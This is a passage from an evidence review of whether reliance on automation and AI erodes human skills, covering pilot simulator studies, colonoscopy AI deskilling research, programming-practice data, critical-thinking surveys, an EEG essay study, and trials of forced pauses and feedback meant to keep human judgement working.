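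The pilots had more trouble navigating by ground radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All of them said they had trained thoroughly in this, but none had practised it recently.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning in to the beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
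| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without an error. Nearly all of them still remembered how to use the beacons. They made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out their position and deciding what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. The flight management computer normally keeps track of all this and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Without it, Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

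### When an instrument is wrong

Navigation is a production skill, but Casner and colleagues also tested a skill close to judging a machine's output. They secretly made three instruments give false readings and switched off the system that warns the crew about such faults.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem (of 16) | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 |
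| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many did not act on it in time. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who had. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed down so much that they set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times.

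This is some of the best evidence that experienced people can have trouble when a machine they rely on gives them wrong information, but it is weaker evidence that they used to do better. The pilots may have been waiting for the warning system, which would have been reasonable on an ordinary flight. Those who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults.

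The researchers also studied what pilots do with the time that automation gives them. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another aspect of the flight, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when they had the flight management computer and 5% of the time when they navigated without it. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

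Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let their minds wander. If so, supervising a machine can count as practice, but only for people who pay attention. The study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation between mind wandering and navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured both in the same session, so an easily distracted pilot could have made more mistakes that day without having lost any skill.

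Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the researchers inferred the decline from the pilots' memories of their training. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, tested them, and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees kept most of their hand-eye skill but became much worse at the mental tasks, such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position. The two studies suggest a similar pattern, although Mengelkoch's pilots had only just learned and had stopped flying altogether.

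### Finding polyps on days without AI

The best-known study from medicine does include a measurement from before the AI arrived. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only this study. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

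Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Given the margin of error, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

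The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If they really did become worse at finding adenomas, even doctors this experienced can lose skill within months.

### Whether the doctors had changed

Critics have objected that the patients may have changed instead. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes them more likely. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences remain. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, which is one reason to agree.

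At the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues counted 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed.

The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Zhou considers this an important gap, since shorter examinations could have lowered the detection rate by themselves.

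The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than the 28.4% before they had AI. An earlier randomised trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, so one would expect a rate of about 34% with AI if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. The rate on both kinds of day could have fallen because the patients or the pace of work changed, or because the doctors lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

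With only 19 doctors, a handful could also largely determine the result. The rate among the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference. The doctors with the highest starting rates may simply have done unusually well that autumn.

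*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that the study's other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is almost the same proportional fall as in the detection rate. It was not significant because the study was too small to rule out chance. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, and doctors found eight cancers in the later period compared with six in the earlier one. If the doctors did miss more growths, they seem to have missed mainly the less serious ones.

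In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on an AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing all of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve what doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say that researchers still have to find out whether the effect is real. The reply does not discuss withdrawal times or the change in patients, though the original paper listed both as limitations.

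Even if the effect is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for someone with 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, especially since these doctors still examined patients without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. If so, these doctors are more like Ruth, who did not use what she knew, than like Tom, who had lost it.

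### A trial that removed the AI

One way to separate the two is to take the AI away completely and see whether performance recovers. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

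| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but this disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations. Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they observed neither learning nor deskilling.

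This is only partly reassuring. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a loss of five percentage points remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had no reason to lose skill.

The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they also gained a lot of ordinary experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Their last set of examinations came about 17 months after their first, on average. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. It also left out the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a loss that affected only those.

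Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. Mori worked on both studies and is well placed to compare them, but the studies also differed in their patients, their AI systems and what they counted.

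A third study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the examination rooms at a single Japanese centre and followed the results for three years. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors worked both with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced kept up a higher rate, and the others' rate did not change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

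*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found large adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. Perhaps the rooms without AI also had more patients with suspected cancer, although the researchers had matched the two groups. Distraction would harm doctors' work only while the AI is on, so it is a different problem from deskilling.

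Finding a polyp is closer to evaluation than to production, because the doctor has to tell abnormal tissue from normal. But the doctors were evaluating the bowel, not the AI's output. None of these studies reports how often doctors found a growth that the AI had missed, or correctly ignored one of its false alarms. The detection rate counts only successes, so it can't show whether doctors became worse at telling abnormal tissue from normal (a lower d′) or only looked less carefully.

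### Accountants without their software, support staff without their AI

When a system is withdrawn, office workers can also find out what skills they have lost. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) described accountants whose firm had withdrawn a system they had long used. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a later case study by the same team, in which reliance on automated software had eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still accountable for.

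This is very close to the worry about AI, because someone accountable for a program's figures must be able to tell when they are wrong. But the evidence comes from what people at the firm told the researchers. Before the accountants began to rely on the software, no one had tested whether they could do the calculations or find errors in them. Some of the trouble may also have come from newer employees who had never learned to do the work by hand, so the firm may have had people like Ines as well as people like Tom. And anyone who gives up a convenient tool is likely to be slow at first, even if they remember what to do.

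Customer-support staff fared better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a call centre where an AI assistant had raised productivity, most of all among new and less skilled workers. The assistant sometimes went down, which let the researchers see how staff performed without it. According to Yao, workers who had used the AI still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it.

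The workers may have learned from the assistant. An AI that suggests a reply shows its user a worked example each time, whereas accounting software may show only the result. But the workers had more experience by the time of the outages and might have become faster anyway. Chat speed also measures production, and doesn't show whether they could tell when the assistant's advice was wrong.

Yao mentions several other studies with mixed results. Recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool put in less effort and stopped improving. Staff in hospital emergency departments learned more slowly after their departments introduced software that made recommendations. But chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, and most of the gain went to weaker players. Yao attributes the chess result to the computer replacing the player's opponent, so the player still has to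 do the thinking.

### Eight years of programming practice

Yao looked for the same distinction in records from 2018 to 2025 of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming and compete in contests. Some people may use AI as a substitute for practice, by having it solve the problems, while others may use it as a complement, by asking for explanations or hints and still solving the problems themselves.

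Codeforces keeps no record of who uses AI, so Yao had to infer it. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution often solves a problem at the first attempt and rarely makes a quick correction and resubmits. Yao combined three such habits into a score, which he treats as a sign of practice with AI. He then compared users who had reached the finals of either of two international contests, which forbid AI and supervise contestants in person, with users who had not. The finalists made up about a quarter of the users.

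Among users who had not reached these finals, those with higher scores improved less on Codeforces after ChatGPT came out. A score one standard deviation higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship between score and rating gain. Yao reasons that people who let AI do their practice would fail the qualifying rounds, so those who get through must be using it to complement their own practice.

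Similarly, among the 67 finalists in the university contest who had started competing after June 2021, when AI tools for programming were already available, those whose habits had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems. The group is small, and because each score belongs to a team of three, it is weak evidence about any one member.

The score is the weakest part of the argument. The habits did not change suddenly when either of the main AI tools came out, and established users did not change theirs when ChatGPT appeared. Newer users differed most from older ones on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to give a correct answer on the first attempt. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain these patterns as well as AI could. For example, some users may have started testing their programs more thoroughly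 before submitting them.

The comparison between the two groups is also fragile. It covers only people who kept practising on the site, and more of the finalists had dropped out. When Yao relaxed the rule for who counted as active, finalists with higher scores also improved less. In addition, university contestants often have coaches and team-mates, who might protect them whatever their habits. Yao calls the difference between the groups suggestive.

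The most useful comparison for judging whether experts lose their skills is between people who joined at different times. Yao reports this comparison for users who never reached the finals.

| First rated contest | Smaller rating gain for a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | about 6 points (could be due to chance) |
| 2019 to June 2021 | about 16 points |
| After June 2021 | about 34 points |

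The figures are approximate because the conversion to standard deviations uses the spread of scores in the whole sample. People who had learned to program in contests long before AI tools existed showed no clear penalty, while those who started with the tools available showed the largest. If the score does measure AI use, this is evidence of never-skilling, in which skill fails to form, rather than deskilling. Yao calls this "erosion".

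Ratings and contest results measure how well people write programs. But contestants on Codeforces can also earn points by finding an input that makes someone else's program fail, which is much closer to what Juan needed to do with the AI's assertion. Comparing records of those attempts from before and after people began to use AI could show whether experienced programmers are getting worse at finding other people's mistakes.

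## Surveys and brain recordings

Yao had to infer from people's habits whether they used AI. In a survey, researchers can ask people directly whether they use AI and how they think while using it. Three surveys and a study of brain activity received much of the publicity about AI and thinking, but none of them tested whether people had become worse at judging reasoning.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had used it for, such as writing code or preparing a leaflet for patients. Asked whether they had thought critically during each task, they answered yes rather than no for 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability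 to evaluate the result.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of a yes. A 60% chance of a yes is odds of 3 to 2, and half of that is 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. By contrast, the odds of a yes were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the result.

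People who answered yes meant many different things by critical thinking, including rewording a prompt and checking that a program ran. Answering no was not always a failure. One person had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do this easily, and saw no need to think about it. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's output was any good, so they can't separate sensible trust from overreliance. A more worrying reason, given by 58 of the 319 participants, was difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject.

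People also compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. Where evaluation was relevant, they said AI had reduced the effort of evaluating in 55% of examples and increased it in 16%. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean that people thought just as critically with the AI's support, handed the thinking over to it, or thought less. Some people confused an easier task with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

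The headline of Al-Sibai (2025), *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, goes further than the paper by Lee and colleagues. Al-Sibai supports it with a quotation about faculties deteriorating from the paper's introduction, but that passage summarises Bainbridge's argument from 1983. Lee and colleagues surveyed people once and tested no skills, so they could not observe a loss.

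### A critical-thinking score without a test

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports that people who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores. The 666 participants lived in the United Kingdom. Most were recruited through social media, and nearly half had a doctorate.

According to the paper, its questionnaire drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has people do tasks such as evaluating arguments and designing experiments. The published questionnaire contains no such tasks. All eight of its critical thinking questions ask people to rate themselves from 1 to 6, for instance on how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Someone who was confident of spotting fake news but always believed it would score high on that last question. Dolan (2025) nevertheless wrote in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by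 encouraging cognitive offloading* that heavier users had "demonstrated weaker critical thinking abilities".

The measure of AI use is also broad. Its main question gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so people may have counted following a film recommendation as using AI. The sections of the questionnaire overlap too. Half of the critical-thinking questions are about how people treat information from AI, and one closely resembles a question in the section on AI use.

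The strength of the correlation is unclear. One table gives −0.49 and another −0.68, which would account for 24% or 46% of the variation between people. The smaller figure may come from a single question, since the text gives −0.494 for the question on evaluating sources. A more complex statistical model accounted for 37% of the variation in the scores, but only about 12% when Gerlich tested it on people left out of the fitting.

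In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* replaced a table that had duplicated another, and said the conclusions were unaffected. But the education figures in the new table still match those in the other table. One table is supposed to cover critical thinking and the other how often people do demanding things like reading books or debating, and two different measures would hardly ever give identical results. The text also describes the critical-thinking table as a comparison of different levels of AI use, but the table has no row for AI use.

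*Highly-Cited "AI Erodes Critical Thinking" Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, from the university teaching centre at UMPI, summarises Pookins's critique of Gerlich's study. Pookins objects to the unrepresentative sample, the self-ratings and the overlapping questions. The allegation that the study was AI-generated is unproven, but the other objections don't depend on it. At most, Gerlich found that people who said they used AI more also described themselves as less careful with information.

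### Students who reflect less and developers who do more

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, came closer to asking about metacognition. They surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated their trust in AI, their use of it and three habits: reflection (which includes noticing gaps in one's understanding), wanting to understand why things work, and critical thinking.

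Students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand. More experience with AI did not seem to protect them.

The three habits were less closely correlated than one might expect. The paper reports an index that approximates the correlation between two scales, ignoring its sign and allowing for measurement error. The index was only 0.07 between critical thinking and the need to understand. It was 0.84 between reflection and trust in AI, higher than between reflection and either of the other two habits, so the students' answers about reflection may partly express their opinion of AI.

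Two of the same researchers also worked on a survey with much more positive answers. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (August 2026) asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. Some said they had learned new skills with AI.

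The researchers asked people to list gains in an optional question. Of the 4,000 developers they invited to take the survey, 8.9% replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. The answers also don't show whether the developers can judge the work they now take on. The researchers warn that some could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Both these developers and those who had learned a great deal could truthfully say that AI had extended their reach.

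A few workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues also described learning. One studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said that later emails needed fewer corrections. But favourable claims can be unreliable too. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports the retraction of a widely cited 2025 paper that claimed large benefits for students' performance and higher-order thinking.

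### When people misjudge their own thinking

All these surveys depend on people noticing how they think, which is a form of monitoring. If AI use impairs monitoring, self-reports are the measure most likely to be wrong. Suppose a light user of AI properly checks 60 of every 100 answers and a heavy user checks 40. The difference a survey finds between them depends on how each misjudges their own checking.

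| Errors in self-report | Light user reports | Heavy user reports | Difference in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Both 10 too high | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Light user 10 too high, heavy user 30 too high | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Light user 10 too high, heavy user 5 too low | 70 | 35 | 35 |

Overconfidence that everyone shares doesn't distort the comparison (second row). But if heavy use makes people worse at noticing what they skip, the survey may find no difference (third row), and its results would be most reassuring where the problem was worst. The result in the fourth row could occur if heavy users had read that AI makes people lazy and judged themselves harshly.

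Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for people who have used AI for years. In the second ChatGPT experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people overestimated their scores by about the same amount with and without AI, as in the second row, but they were tested after a single session. People can even be wrong about whether AI helped or hindered them. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues cite a study by Becker's team in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

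The surveys suggest that AI users notice some effects on their thinking. The workers admitted to not thinking critically in about 40% of their examples, and one of the 50 people Gerlich interviewed said, "I feel like I'm losing my ability to think critically." But people can more easily notice that they have stopped checking than that they have lost the ability to check. Ruth could accurately report that she hadn't looked for the fault in Juan's assertion, while Tom might report the same thing without realising that looking would no longer have helped him.

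### Who chooses to use AI

Even if everyone described themselves accurately, the correlations could arise because people who think less critically choose to use AI more. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* describes the need to understand as a stable difference between learners. If it is stable, it is more likely to influence how much students use AI than to result from it. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues assume in their statistical model that AI use affects students' habits, but the model can't test this because a correlation is equally strong in both directions. They acknowledge that they found associations, not causes.

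Causation could run in both directions. The same paper suggests a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits of thought and weaker habits lead them to use more AI. To test whether AI use weakens these habits, researchers would have to measure them before the students began using AI heavily.

A third factor could also cause both AI use and less critical thinking. A sales representative in the survey by Lee and colleagues had a daily quota, which led them to use AI and left them little time to think about the results. Similarly, Gerlich's younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower than older participants did, but people may become more careful with sources as they get older, whatever tools they use.

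Lee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking each person about several tasks, so their results don't come only from comparing careful people with careless ones. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and an easy task gives people good reason to trust the AI and little reason to think hard. This could produce the same correlation even if AI didn't affect anyone's thinking.

### Brain activity during essay writing

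Brain recordings don't depend on what people believe about themselves, and researchers can decide who uses AI during the recording. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded 54 people writing essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One group of 18 wrote with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and a third with no tools, and everyone used the same method for three sessions.

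The researchers report that connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different electrodes are related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. That group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written without tools used it. Only 18 people took part, divided between the two groups. The paper reports that the former ChatGPT users' connectivity did not fully recover.

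Chow wrote in TIME that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay", often copying and pasting by the end. That would be a drop in effort, and people who copy an essay may still be able to write one. The study's term, "cognitive debt", suggests a more lasting effect. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups the study's use of the term with the student survey's, describing both as a decline in people's mental engagement and skills.

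Weaker connectivity during a task is not evidence of lost ability. Legs do less work in a lift than on the stairs, but measuring them in the lift can't show whether someone can still climb. Likewise, people who have ChatGPT write part of an essay have less writing to do, so one would expect them to show different brain activity, feel less ownership of the essay and remember less of its wording.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that lower connectivity could reflect a shift in attention, a different strategy or less motivation. They also explain that the study counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more of these connections than the group without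 tools.

The sample was small for so many comparisons. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The paper describes up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. With 1,000 tests and no real differences, about 50 would be significant at the usual threshold unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers mention a correction, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell whether they had applied it throughout.

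People who used a search engine could quote from their essays about as well as people who used nothing, so their behaviour does not fit a simple pattern in which more outside help means less learning. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT according to the paper's results section, but less accurately according to its discussion.

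The fourth session comes closest to a test of lasting effects, because the former ChatGPT users had to write alone. But everyone wrote on topics they had seen before, and no group kept its original tool for a fourth session, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of familiarity. They also had no recording of the ChatGPT users writing alone before the first session. Without this starting point, which Fan calls K₀, weak connectivity in the fourth session can't show that anything had declined.

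## Trials of ways to keep human judgement working

Researchers can test ways of protecting people's judgement even though they disagree about how much AI erodes it. Which ones might work depends on why a person's judgement fails. Ines never learned to write tests without AI and Tom has stopped writing them, so both need to do more of the work themselves. Ruth needs something to make her use what she already knows. The hospital trustee couldn't judge a twenty-step drug analysis however carefully she read it, so she needs someone to change what she has to judge.

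### Telling learners what they have handed over

In the trial at the Turkish high school, a chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers prevented most of the harm to students' exam results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to protect learning without withholding answers. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it.

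Two of those four groups also read a short message after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding of the next problem. It did not tell them how much help to ask for.

Two groups, one of which also got the messages, earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had requested. They got 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

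| Group | People | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report that the messages had odds ratios of 0.47 for asking for a full answer and 1.51 for solving a test problem. If someone has a 50% chance of asking for the answer, the odds are 1 to 1. The messages would multiply those odds by 0.47, lowering the chance to about 32%. They would also raise a 50% chance of solving a test problem to about 60%.

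The averages changed less than the odds ratios. People in the two groups with messages asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% in the two AI groups without them. They scored about 65.5% on the test, compared with 60%. The odds ratios estimate the change for a single person, and many people had little room to change, since about six in ten of those who had only the assistant never asked for a full answer.

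The evidence for both effects is fairly weak. The margin of error for each odds ratio reaches 1, which would mean no effect. The results count as statistically significant because the researchers had decided in advance to test only for changes in the expected direction. The messages brought scores to about the level of people without AI, but people who had the assistant without the messages had not clearly scored below that level, so there was little harm to undo. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer had already discouraged some people from getting it.

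The points had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. They made people use the assistant less, but people still asked for the full answer on 63% of the problems where they sought help, compared with 51% for people who had only the messages.

People who read the messages, which the researchers call "metacognitive feedback", were no better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the messages seem to have changed control without improving monitoring. After asking for one full answer, people also asked for the next one 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them. They may therefore have needed continued reminders. The test came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the habit or the learning lasted. It also measured how well people solved fraction problems, not how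 well they judged someone else's working.

### Refresher practice

Tom once knew how to write good tests, so occasional practice might be enough for him. Aviation has long had similar advice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots still flew well by hand but had trouble navigating without the computer. This suggests that hand-flying alone may protect the wrong skill, since a pilot who takes the controls while a computer tracks the aircraft's position gets little practice at navigating. Regular training with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the pilots either. Similarly, Tom could write a test by hand every Friday and still lose the habit of asking what the AI's tests leave out.

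Evidence from other skills is mixed. In Tatel's analysis, people who occasionally performed a task during the gap lost accuracy more slowly. Over a year, the difference would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the analysis compares different studies of different tasks, so something other than practice could explain the difference. Tatel also describes simple refresher exercises for soldiers, which often failed.

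The best spacing between sessions is also hard to know. If the Bjorks are right that practice adds more when recall has become difficult, Tom would gain more per session by practising every few months than every week. But he would be more likely to accept a bad test during a longer gap. Long gaps suit skills that people can safely relearn slowly, and are risky for those they may need without warning, such as CPR.

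A refresher for reviewers would have them practise judging, and some evidence suggests that people get better at it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues repeatedly drew on the same pool of people to check whether sentences written by Google's AI were factually accurate. Working without help, people were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last. Practice is the obvious explanation, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the rounds in between, and less able people may have been more likely to drop out.

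### Making people stop and think

Ruth already has the skill, so practice would not address her problem. Researchers have tried to slow people like her down with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

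The best-known test with AI predates ChatGPT. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some designs, people saw the suggestion at once. In others, they had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see it. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

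| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after one of the three forced pauses | 27% | 57% |

Forced pauses recovered a little less than half the accuracy that people lost when they saw a wrong suggestion. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first.

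The pauses left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals after a pause, against 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. At these rates, a pause would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. With a more accurate AI, a pause would be worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

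People also found the designs with pauses more complex. Those who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily choose a harmful one. The pauses mainly helped people who said they enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right 11% of the time with a pause and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

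Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed most clearly among people who did not enjoy thinking hard. In two experiments described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people finding the shortest route through a network or correcting spelling and grammar relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw only part of the explanation.

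In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how often people rejected wrong advice separately from how often they rejected right advice. They gave 400 people two kinds of problem, one of them logic questions from the American law school admission test. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. One group saw ordinary advice. The second also saw a one-sentence reminder to verify it, the third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and the fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice.

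| Advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 34% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Without the final answer | 63% | 42% | 0.5 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages. Both highlighting and leaving out the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but people seem to have rejected more right advice too. Only the reminder clearly improved how well people told right advice from wrong, and it didn't do so on the second task, estimating quantities. Each group judged fewer than 100 pieces of right and wrong advice on the logic questions, so the differences in d′ are uncertain. Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

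All three changes also made people rate the advice as less helpful. On the estimation task, people who had to work out the final answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, as people who saw ordinary advice.

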